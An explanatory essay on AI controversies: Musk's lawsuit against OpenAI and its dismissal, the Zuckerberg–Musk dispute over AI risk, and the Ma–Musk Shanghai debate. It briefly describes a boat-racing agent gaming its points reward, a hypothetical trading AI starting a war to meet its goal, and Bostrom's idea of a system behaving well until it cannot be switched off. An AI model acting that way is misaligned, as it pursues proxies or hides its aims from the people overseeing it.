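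By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, sought control of that arm, failed to get it, and left. OpenAI also says he never treated the nonprofit as independent. As evidence, it says that early in 2017 he asked it to send researchers to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, then hired one of them. During the negotiations, he suggested that his co-founders ask his former colleagues about him, and one former colleague warned that he tended to vilify people who quit his companies.

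The company's lawyers made the accusation most bluntly in OpenAI (2025), a motion to end the case without a trial, where they called Musk "a frustrated commercial competitor seeking to slow down a mission-driven market leader". According to the motion, OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. In January 2026 OpenAI valued its nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times as much, and said the nonprofit was on track to become the best-resourced in history.

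The nonprofit gained, but it once owned everything OpenAI made and now owns about a quarter of the company. Whether that was a good exchange depends on what the share it gave up would have been worth without outside money. Karpathy warned in 2018 that OpenAI was burning cash, which suggests that share might have been worth very little. A charity that depends on investors may also find it harder to slow down or withhold a product for safety's sake, even if it has the legal right to.

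Both accusations could be true, since Musk could be trying to hurt a competitor that did break a promise to its donors. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. They weren't running a competitor, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss their complaint as an attempt to hurt a rival, as it had Musk's. That same month, California's attorney general, whose office supervises charities, declined to join Musk's case.

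### The lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. Within a week, OpenAI published some of his old emails, which showed that he had backed its plans, according to Fortune's *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (2024). He dropped the suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August, in a case that grew to 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed half of them early on. Musk later gave up his lead claim, that the founders had broken a contract with him.

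In February 2025 Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an attempt to block its conversion into a for-profit business. Altman replied on X (formerly Twitter) that he would buy Twitter for a tenth of that. Musk also asked the judge to freeze the conversion until the trial, but she refused (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). OpenAI countersued in April, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit.

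In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It completed a milder restructuring in October, but Musk continued his lawsuit. The restructuring gave Microsoft 27 per cent of the new company and the nonprofit 26 per cent, and left the nonprofit in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk's main remaining claim was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. An ordinary gift to a charity's general funds doesn't create a trust, but a gift for a particular purpose can, and the charity must then keep to that purpose. Musk said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had attached no conditions. It also argued that he had no right to sue because he had paid through intermediaries, mostly funds at Vanguard and Fidelity that take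 legal ownership of a donor's money before passing it on. The judge rejected that argument in January 2026. Accepting it would have left many American donors unable to enforce the terms of their gifts. She left the dispute over Musk's conditions for trial.

The condition about open source looks weak. OpenAI's founding certificate promised only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and Musk had accepted early on that it might share less. The other condition is stronger, because in his "final straw" email of September 2017 he told his co-founders to go their own way or continue as a nonprofit. By then, though, he had stopped his quarterly donations. After he left the board, he paid a little under $10 million more in rent, about a quarter of everything he gave. For the rest of his contributions, he would have had to rely on what the founders said and wrote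 in earlier years, when he had his own doubts about the nonprofit form.

### The trial and the verdict

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, put the sum at stake at more than $130 billion and said almost no one thought Musk could win the trial. Musk had asked that month for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and for Altman to leave its board. According to Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk threatens to make Sam Altman to most hated man*, shortly before the trial he wrote "If you insist, so be it" in a message, now part of the court record, warning that Brockman and Altman would become the most hated men in America.

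The jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Musk, who testified first, admitted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice he called common in the industry. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him that the company's investments broke any commitment. Little of the testimony concerned the danger of AI, which had brought OpenAI's founders together. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, the judge ruled existential risk outside the scope of the trial.

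On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. California law gave him three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, his claim that OpenAI's leaders had unfairly profited from his gifts. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, so whether he had met the deadlines depended on what had happened, and what he knew or should have known, by August 2021 and August 2022.

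Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have seen the full extent of it until 2023. This was a serious argument, because Altman had not told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and work, and in January the judge had thought it strong enough to put to a jury. But the legal time limits start running when a person has learned enough to make a reasonable person investigate, even if he doesn't yet know everything. Musk had testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. He had received the term sheet in 2018, and he had said publicly in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. His "bait and switch" text of October 2022 fell within both time limits, but by then he had been making much the same complaint for two years. The Ringer (2026) noted that the last of his three phases conveniently began in about 2022, and thought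 this part of his testimony made little impression on the jury.

The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. According to Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed, because it depended on the main claim, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

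OpenAI won the case on the time limits, without a decision on whether it had betrayed its mission. The questions about time limits came first on the verdict form, and once the jurors had answered them, they had no reason to decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly.

Musk also can't cite the verdict as proof that his claim was sound, though he has tried. He called it a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and "The only question is WHEN they did it!" A jury can find that a claim was filed too late without believing it would have succeeded if filed on time. Musk's side had also agreed in advance to the verdict form that put timing first. Time limits serve a purpose in a case like this one, in which witnesses were trying to remember conversations from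 nine years earlier and investors had since put billions of dollars into the company he wanted to unwind.

### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because letting the result stand would encourage people "to loot charities", according to The American Bazaar. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts readily correct legal errors but seldom overturn findings of fact, and DW reports that she regarded the lateness of his suit as a question of fact. His best argument would probably be that she applied the wrong rule for when the time limit for suing began. No Ninth Circuit decision had been reported by early December 2026, so the dismissal stands.

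Musk's AI company, xAI, has been fighting OpenAI separately. In June, a San Francisco judge dismissed its trade secrets suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers the appeal xAI filed in July, which is unrelated to the charity. In Texas, the company, now called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone but continued its antitrust claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

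## Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk on whether the warnings were irresponsible

### The dinner in Palo Alto

On 19 November 2014, less than four weeks after Musk spoke of summoning the demon, Zuckerberg had him to dinner at home in Palo Alto, California. Zuckerberg thought Musk was alarmist, and he also invited LeCun, another researcher from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. They tried to talk Musk out of his fears. LeCun told Metz that Musk answered, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

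LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg, is the only guest Metz quotes. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so nobody outside the room knows which arguments the Facebook side used. LeCun's account is at least fair to Musk, who comes across as sincere.

A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on self-driving cars at Tesla. The request was not necessarily hypocritical, because a person can fear machines more intelligent than people and still want self-driving cars. Musk and Facebook agreed about much of the AI that companies could sell at the time.

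### Zuckerberg's remarks in 2016

In January 2016 Zuckerberg announced that he would spend the year building an AI butler for his house. Answering comments about it on Facebook, he wrote that some people "fear-monger about how AI is a huge danger". TheBlaze (2016) reports that he found this danger far-fetched and much less likely than disasters caused by disease or violence. He compared only how likely these disasters were. Most people who worried about AI would have agreed that an epidemic was more likely, but they worried about AI because it might kill everyone, whereas an epidemic would leave survivors.

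The next month, at a mobile phone trade show, Zuckerberg said that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works". He pointed out that most AI of the time relied on recognising patterns such as faces and voices, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016). He was right about that, but people may not need to understand intelligence to build it. Steam engines ran for about a century before anyone worked out the physics of heat.

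Zuckerberg made the "hysterical" remark to Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, in an interview for the newspaper Welt am Sonntag. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* paraphrases him as describing Musk's reaction as "a little more on the hysterical side of things", which is milder than the single word later reports repeated. He argued that chess computers were clever only because people had designed them to be, and that "the default is that all the machines that we build serve humans".

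The chess comparison was already out of date. On 27 January DeepMind had announced AlphaGo, which learned much of its Go play on its own and later made moves that baffled experts. Two weeks earlier LeCun, Zuckerberg's chief adviser on the subject, had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. The only risk Zuckerberg allowed for, that people might mess something up, was the one Musk was worried about, so the two differed mainly about how easily that could happen.

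Zuckerberg wasn't talking about AI when he told Facebook's developers on 12 April 2016 that it takes courage to "choose hope over fear". The Singju Post's transcript shows that he had just criticised people who want to build walls, slow immigration and reduce trade. CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg talks drones, bots -- and takes a jab at Trump* (2016) took the remark as a dig at Donald Trump. Within weeks, a New York Times employee asking Musk for comment presented the phrase as Zuckerberg's philosophy on AI.

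He turned to AI much later in the speech and made the argument he would use against Musk the following year. He described a system that could diagnose skin cancer from a photograph as accurately as the best doctors. Because Facebook published its AI tools, he said, a 10 per cent improvement in its own systems would also make other people's systems 10 per cent better at diagnosing disease. The figure was only an illustration, but this sharing was why he thought a social network's research could save lives.

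### Musk's speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk talked about the survival of civilisation before he talked about work, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He said that AI seemed "so ethereal" that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Fortune (2017) reported the same day that he also called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization".

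Musk began his case for acting early by describing how governments usually come to regulate an industry. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years the government sets up an agency. He thought this had been bad but bearable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because each failure hurt some people but left society intact, and the survivors could learn from it. If AI could harm everyone at once, there might be no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

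Musk then argued that companies couldn't slow down on their own. A firm that held back would lose to one that didn't, and its shareholders would ask why it was moving so slowly. A regulator could make all of them pause until it was satisfied that continuing was safe. The pressure to compete would remain even if every chief executive were as frightened as Musk. His own laboratory, OpenAI, was an example. Its founders were planning that same month to turn it into a company so that it could keep up with Google.

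CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports Musk's example of how a disaster might start: he told the governors that "deep intelligence in the network" could start wars by manipulating information. He had told a similar story in a Werner Herzog documentary, which Vanian (2017) quotes in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*. In that story, a hedge fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. It does so because its owner forgot to rule out war, not because it hates people.

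OpenAI had seen something like this on a very small scale. It trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. Metz reports that the program won points by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. This example doesn't explain how a trading program could start a war, but the boat-racing program did go wrong in the same way, by pursuing points instead of what its makers wanted.

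Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. He told Musk he was surprised by the suggestion "to bring regulations before we know exactly what we're dealing with", Connecticut Public (2017) reported. It was a good objection, because rules written without understanding a technology may forbid the wrong thing and be hard to repeal. Musk answered that a new agency should study what companies were doing before writing any rules. "Right now the government doesn't even have insight," he said, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*.

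That answers most of Ducey's point, but Musk's favourite comparison, with the Federal Aviation Administration, still has a problem. The agency's inspectors can judge an aircraft because engineers have spent a century finding out why aircraft crash. In 2017 nobody knew what test a safe AI system should pass, so laboratories that needed an inspector's approval might have waited indefinitely. An American agency also couldn't have stopped a laboratory in Beijing.

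The argument also depends on the first serious accident being too big to survive. If AI fails in small ways first, governments can learn from those failures, as they did with cars. Musk gave the governors no reason to rule this out. Bostrom had offered one in his book, arguing that a sufficiently clever system might behave well until people could no longer switch it off.

John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was more receptive than Ducey. He said he had spent more time thinking about Musk's remarks than about anything else he heard that weekend.

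### The exchange of 23 to 25 July

Eight days after the speech, Zuckerberg broadcast live on Facebook from his back garden while he smoked a brisket. A viewer who had seen an interview in which Musk said AI was his largest fear for the future asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg read the question aloud, according to Clifford in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. He criticised "naysayers" in his answer without naming Musk, but viewers knew whom he meant because he had just read out Musk's name.

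World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* has the fullest text of Zuckerberg's answer. He said he was optimistic about AI and couldn't understand people who tried to "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called this "really negative" and in some ways pretty irresponsible. He accepted that people could use any technology for good or ill, and that its makers had to be careful about what they built. But he found slowing AI development "really questionable". He said people who argued against AI were arguing against cars that wouldn't have accidents and against better diagnosis for the sick. He added, "I just don't see how in good conscience some people can do that," as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017).

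Zuckerberg's criticism was partly unfair to Musk, who hadn't argued against AI and whose company was trying to sell the safer cars that Zuckerberg wanted. But Musk had told the governors that companies should "slow down" until regulators were satisfied, so Zuckerberg was right to ask what harm slowing down would do.

Musk replied early on Tuesday 25 July, when someone on Twitter linked to an article about the broadcast. "I've talked to Mark about this," he wrote. "His understanding of the subject is limited." The only such talk on record is their 2014 dinner. Another user suggested that Musk win over the user and fellow sceptics with strong arguments in a well-written blog post. Musk answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon…" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). He had given his arguments to the governors ten days earlier,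 but his widely read tweet about Zuckerberg included none of them.

That evening Zuckerberg posted congratulations to a Facebook team for winning the best paper prize at a computer vision conference, and wrote about how AI could help with healthcare and self-driving cars. Vanian took the mention of the prize as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. That may be right, but the post didn't name Musk, and a chief executive might have congratulated the team anyway. The archive entry for the post, *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award* (Zuckerberg, 2017), gives its subject as how better basic research improves systems.

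The conference gave two best paper awards that year (CVPR, 2017). Facebook's was *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, which had four authors, including the Facebook researcher Laurens van der Maaten. A neural network for recognising pictures passes each image through a series of layers. In most earlier designs, each layer mainly used the output of the one just before it. In this design, each layer in a block receives the output of all the earlier layers in that block, so the network can reuse earlier results and needs fewer adjustable numbers to do the same job.

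Musk had questioned what Zuckerberg himself understood about machines that might surpass people. The prize was good evidence that Facebook employed people who understood image recognition, which Musk hadn't denied, but a better way of recognising pictures has no bearing on whether anyone could control such a machine.

### What a delay would cost

Neither man quantified the argument about lives, but a rough calculation is easy. The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Suppose that self-driving cars would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that a cautious rule would delay the cars by one year. Drivers would switch gradually, but the delay would push the whole changeover back by a year, so in the long run about 600,000 more people would die.

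About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

fall in the chance of catastrophe × 7.5 billion > 600,000.

The delay must therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.008 percentage points, or 1 in 12,500. Other assumptions give other thresholds.

| Share of road deaths AI would prevent | Length of delay | Lives the delay costs | Fall in the chance of catastrophe that would outweigh them |
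|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 120,000 | 1 in 62,500 |
| 50% | 1 year | 600,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 50% | 5 years | 3 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| 90% | 10 years | 10.8 million | About 1 in 700 |

Zuckerberg could fairly include deaths that AI might prevent through medicine. About 56 million people died of all causes in 2017. If better diagnosis and better-chosen drugs would prevent one death in twenty, a year's delay would mean another 2.8 million deaths in addition to the 600,000 on the roads, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,200. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction would lower it again.

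These thresholds are low, which favours Musk, but they refer to how much the delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe, not to the chance itself. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent, and a year of extra care removes a hundredth of that risk. The reduction is then 1 in 10,000, just enough to justify a one-year delay to cars that would halve road deaths. If the year removes only a thousandth of the risk, the reduction is 1 in 100,000, and the delay causes eight times as many deaths as it prevents. If careful laboratories wait while careless ones carry on, the delay might even increase the risk, and then no estimate of the danger would justify it.

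So Musk needed to show both that AI was dangerous and that people would use the extra time well. His plan for an agency to study the technology was a start. Zuckerberg never pressed him on the second point, though it was probably the weakest part of Musk's case.

There is also good reason to distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by everyone on Earth. Governments can count road deaths, but nobody can measure a 1 in 12,500 chance of something that has never happened, and guesses at such numbers could justify banning almost anything. But Zuckerberg had to guess too. To conclude that slowing down was wrong, he had to be confident that it would reduce the danger by less than these very small amounts, and calling the danger "far-fetched" doesn't establish that.

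### Different kinds of AI

The calculation holds only if a rule to prevent a catastrophe would also delay self-driving cars. Such a rule might not delay them, because the two men were partly talking about different systems.

In late April 2016 Zuckerberg told financial analysts that within five to ten years computers might be better than people at seeing, hearing and using language. BigDATAwire (2016) reported that the benefits he had in mind included a better Facebook news feed. "That doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better," he added, according to CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years*. Each of these systems would do one kind of task.

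Musk was worried about a "digital super-intelligence that exceeds us in every way by a lot". He said that even if it were kind, people would be so far beneath it that they would be like house cats, and that he didn't love the idea of being one. The news agency AFP recalled these remarks in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). Some reporters noticed at the time that the two men were talking about different kinds of AI. ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* (2017) explained that Musk didn't mean the AI in personal assistants. An analyst called Jude told Jones, who was writing for TechNewsWorld, that Zuckerberg was thinking of AI for particular applications, whereas Musk feared a computer that "wakes up" and takes over.

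If they had disagreed only about that, both could have had what they wanted. Governments could have let companies improve cars and medical scans as fast as they liked while monitoring any laboratory that tried to build AGI. Few of the lives in the table would have been at stake.

But the two kinds of AI aren't easy to separate. In his speech to developers, Zuckerberg said that researchers were using much of the same technology to find planets, improve self-driving cars and diagnose diseases. If so, the overlap supports Zuckerberg, because limiting the most general systems could also slow the useful ones, but it also supports Musk, because work on useful products would bring the dangerous system closer.

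Musk himself made it easy to mistake self-driving cars for part of the threat. He told the governors that transport accounted for about 12 per cent of jobs and would be among the first things to become fully autonomous, and in the same answer he warned of the end of civilisation.

They also disagreed about timing. Zuckerberg thought AGI was too far off to plan for, so he considered any sacrifice for it now a waste. Musk thought governments acted so slowly that they had to start before the danger was visible.

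### How AI researchers responded

Most of the researchers reporters quoted that month were closer to Zuckerberg's view. Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, said that Musk's concerns focused on "rather far-fetched super-intelligence take-over scenarios". He thought Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate, according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington responded to the speech by tweeting one word, "Sigh". He later told Wired that many researchers had tried unsuccessfully to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

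But several of them weren't optimists like Zuckerberg. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, tweeted that AI made "a few existing threats worse" and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. He most feared that governments or others would control whole populations with armies of propaganda bots. His colleague David Ha worried that people would use machine learning to hide unethical behaviour. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes Ryan Calo, who studies robotics law and policy, as finding it "always interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing people when someone had already died in a self-driving car that Musk had built.

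Zuckerberg said Musk's warnings were irresponsible because they might delay useful technology. Chollet, Ha and Calo called Musk irresponsible because they thought AI posed plenty of dangers and he was directing attention to the wrong ones. Their complaint also applied to Zuckerberg, since Facebook was one of the places where propaganda bots operated.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned the credentials of Musk's side. In an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he said that Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and others who called AI an existential threat didn't work in AI themselves. This was true of the people he named, but Hassabis and Sutskever both worked in AI and took the danger seriously. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Metz that the systems researchers were creating were very powerful and that "we cannot understand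 their impact."

Brooks took the dispute further in March 2018, at a private conference that Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, held in Palm Springs. When the writer Sam Harris argued that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe, Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." He thought the claim unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. He had a point, since no experiment available in 2018 could have tested it, but no experiment could have shown that superintelligence would be safe either.

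Reporters sought reactions to Musk, and annoyed people tend to respond. The quotations therefore show that respected researchers thought he was exaggerating, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

### What the two men said later

Musk sounded more practical in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017), which reported on 4 August 2017 that he wanted governments to study AI. This was the first of the two steps he had already described to the governors. By the following summer, he and Zuckerberg were both declining to discuss their long argument in detail.

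By then, each had said something that supported the other's case. On a call with Tesla's investors in 2018, Musk criticized journalists for paying too little attention to the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Zuckerberg had said nearly the same thing over the brisket. In April 2018, Zuckerberg told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and called this a central question for the next decade and beyond. Two years earlier, he had assured Döpfner that machines would serve people by default, an assurance that is harder to rely on if their makers can't tell why the machines act as they do.

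In September 2023 both men attended a closed meeting on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in Washington. Musk said afterwards that the government would probably create a regulatory agency (Fortune, 2023). Six years after Musk's speech in Providence, the agency he had asked for still didn't exist, so his warnings had not yet caused the kind of delay that Zuckerberg feared.

Zuckerberg has changed his mind about how far off the technology is. In July 2025 he said that Meta's AI systems had begun improving themselves and that superintelligence was in sight, according to a headline on the technology site Slashdot. He still opposed a slowdown in September 2026, but he could no longer argue, as he could in 2016, that the danger was too remote to justify any delay. He had to argue instead that people could build superintelligence quickly and still keep it under control.

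## Jack Ma and Elon Musk on whether machines can surpass people

On 29 August 2019, Jack Ma told Elon Musk that machines cleverer than people were impossible. They were speaking in Shanghai at the opening ceremony of the second World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which Chinese ministries and the city government organise together. In 2016, Zuckerberg had thought such machines were too far off to plan for.

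### The conversation

Li Qiang, then the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and later China's premier, gave the opening remarks, according to SenseTime's *WAIC 2019 Kicks Off in Shanghai* (2019). Alibaba was one of the conference's 27 main partners, as the organisers' press release shows, and its spokeswoman announced the talk three days beforehand. The talk lasted 45 minutes according to South China Morning Post's *AI face-off*, or an hour according to AFP (2019).

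Ma and Musk spoke without a moderator. Ma introduced most of the topics, and some of the questions came from Chinese internet users. Pandaily's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference* described the exchange as "alternating monologues". Simon Zhang, a technology worker in the audience, had the same impression and thought Musk was jet-lagged, according to BusinessLIVE's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old* (2019).

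*Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, by Boreham and Ding, provides a transcript that contains some mishearings but shows how loosely the two men's remarks were connected. Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) printed the best exchanges in a different order, which made the talk look more like a debate. In those extracts, Musk says "famous last words" after Ma says it is impossible for machines to control people. In the transcript, Musk says it near the beginning, after Ma has said only that street-smart people aren't afraid of AI. Ma makes the stronger claim much later.

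### Clever machines and wise people

Ma, who said he was "not a tech guy", began by saying that 99.99 per cent of people's predictions about the future had been wrong. "Including that one?" Musk joked. If forecasts are almost always wrong, Ma couldn't be sure of his own forecast that machines would never control people.

Ma's main argument was that people had invented computers, but he had never seen a computer invent a person. He added that people could not even make a mosquito. He concluded that humans could never create anything smarter than themselves, and said this was "according to the science", without citing any research.

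Ma's conclusion doesn't follow, because people often make things that can do what they can't. Ma gave an example when he said that only a stupid person would race a car on foot. AlphaGo is a stronger example, because Ma could have replied that speed isn't intelligence. It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, though its programmers would have lost to him. They didn't need to know the winning moves, because they had written a procedure for learning. The program played a huge number of games against itself and adjusted its play towards whatever won. Its strength depended on the procedure, the games and the computing power, so the programmers' skill at Go did not limit it.

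Musk replied that there had once been no humans and that "we are not the last step in evolution". This is a good answer to Ma's general rule. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced people, so a thing can be more intelligent than whatever produced it. Musk weakened the point by adding that people now have heating and grow food. People had much the same brains before farming, and have since accumulated knowledge rather than become more intelligent.

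Ma's mosquito example shows that people can't yet copy living things, but they may not have to copy them to surpass them. Nobody can build an albatross, yet aircraft fly faster than one. This removes Ma's reason for thinking that people can't build a machine cleverer than themselves, though it doesn't prove that they will.

Ma also called computers clever and people smart, saying that cleverness came from knowledge and smartness from experience. He later added that wise people know what they don't want. He thought machines would always do better at anything that involves order and logic, and people at anything that doesn't. He said machines at Ant Financial, Alibaba's payments affiliate, learned fraudsters' tricks because people who want to do harm have reasons, while people who fall in love have none.

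Ma's description of what machines could do was already out of date. AlphaGo had learned from experience, though only of Go. Companies that Alibaba had invested in were selling software that recognised faces, a task for which nobody can write down the rules. AI has since overtaken people at many other tasks. When Musk asked Ma to name something people did better than a computer, Ma replied that people would invent tools much cleverer than computers, which if anything supported Musk's argument.

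Ma's argument was stronger when he talked about feeling. "Computer have chips, man have the heart," he said. A program that wins at Go has shown skill, but winning doesn't show that it enjoyed the game. A machine might write a better love letter than any person without loving anyone, and most people who received the letter would care whether the writer loved them. Whether a machine could ever feel love is the question about consciousness that Page and Musk had left unsettled.

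Ma also said that people designed chess and Go to play with one another, so he saw no reason to play a computer. People still run races more than a century after the invention of the car. A better machine doesn't make an activity pointless if it matters that a person does it, so this part of Ma's view would hold even if machines surpassed people at every task.

Ma's remark about wisdom also holds up, but it doesn't support his optimism. A machine could be brilliant at achieving its goals and still be hopeless at judging which goals are worth having. Bostrom's book had warned of such a machine. Ma told the audience he was sure that machines would become "much more clever than human beings", and if he was right that they would never be wise, people had more reason to worry about them.

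### Musk's chimpanzee

Musk argued that people underestimate AI because they picture it as a smart human. He asked whether a chimpanzee could really understand people, and thought the gap between people and AI would probably be much larger than the one between chimpanzees and people. He said the biggest mistake AI researchers made was assuming that they themselves were intelligent.

Musk was right that human intelligence needn't be the highest possible. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither limit. But he then made the mistake he was warning against by treating a machine like a clever human. He said that a computer would find people so slow that it would "get impatient", as if it were talking to a tree. A program could do other work while waiting for an answer, or simply wait.

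Musk drew his evidence mostly from games. By 2019 a phone could beat the world chess champion, and AlphaGo Zero had beaten AlphaGo by 100 games to nil, though Musk credited that score to its successor, AlphaZero. He saw AI mastering games with increasing "degrees of freedom", meaning roughly how many ways a situation can develop. Draughts has about 10²⁰ possible positions, chess around 10⁴⁴ and Go around 10¹⁷⁰. Musk expected AI to work its way up to reality, which has the most freedom of all.

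The number of possibilities is a poor measure of difficulty, though. A small child can cross a cluttered room but can't play draughts well, even though the room has vastly more possible arrangements than a draughts board. Games also have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of them. A program that has to run a hospital or bring up a child can't practise that way. Machines' record in games was good evidence that they could surpass their makers, but weaker evidence that they would do so at everything.

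Musk nevertheless said it was "guaranteed", unless civilisation ended first. Earlier he had compared Pong, a 1970s video game with two rectangles and a square, with the realistic games of 2019, and argued that any rate of improvement at all would eventually make games indistinguishable from reality. That is true if the improvements don't shrink. But suppose a program starts at zero, human ability is 1, and each year's gain is half the one before:

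1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

The program would keep improving forever but never get more than halfway. Musk needed a reason to expect that progress would not slow this way, but he didn't give one in Shanghai.

### Brain implants

Musk's answer to being surpassed was to merge with the machines. He had already said this was necessary to overcome the threat, in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. In Shanghai he argued that people are already cyborgs, since forgetting a phone feels like missing a limb, but that their connection to computers is far too slow. He estimated that a person communicates at a few hundred bits per second, or a few thousand at most, and a computer at a terabit (a trillion bits) per second. At 300 bits per second, a person would need about a century to communicate what a computer sends in one second.

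Musk added that people take in information much faster than they give it out, because they can look at pictures and video. He said that typing with two thumbs instead of ten fingers had made their output even slower. He hoped that Neuralink's implants would speed up the connection between people and computers, and he wanted other companies to develop implants too.

An implant could help someone who is paralysed and can't speak or type. It is less clear that it would help humanity keep up with a superintelligence, because communication is only part of what makes people slow. Most listeners can follow a recording at one and a half times its normal speed, but nobody can follow it at a hundred times, because even though the sound reaches the ear, the listener can't understand it fast enough. A terabit connection to the brain would likewise deliver information faster than a person could understand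 it.

The computer could do the understanding instead, but then the person would contribute little, as Alexander argued about merging with AI. A faster connection also doesn't determine whether the person or the machine is in charge. If the machine had its own goals, it might influence the person more easily through an implant than through a screen.

Musk also said that people would one day be able to upload any subject to their brains instantly, as characters do in the film *The Matrix*, or save and restore their minds as they would a video game. Both would require scientists to understand how the brain stores skills and memories well enough to write new ones, which is much harder than reading its signals. AFP called this part of the talk "an unabashed plug" for Neuralink, which it was, but Musk had been worried about AI for years before he founded the company.

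### Shorter weeks and fewer babies

Ma thought AI would let people work three days a week, four hours a day. Electric light had given people time in the evening to sing karaoke or go dancing, he said, and AI would give them more time to enjoy being human. His grandfather had visited three cities, his father 30 and he about 300, and he expected his grandchildren to visit 3,000. He wasn't worried about unemployment, because people had feared new technology for 200 years and it had created plenty of jobs.

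A 12-hour week is possible if workers produce much more per hour. The table shows how long it would take to reach one if output per worker stayed the same and people took all the gains as free time instead of higher pay.

| Working week at the start | Rise in output per hour needed | Years if it grows 2% a year | Years if it grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 3.3 times | 61 | 25 |
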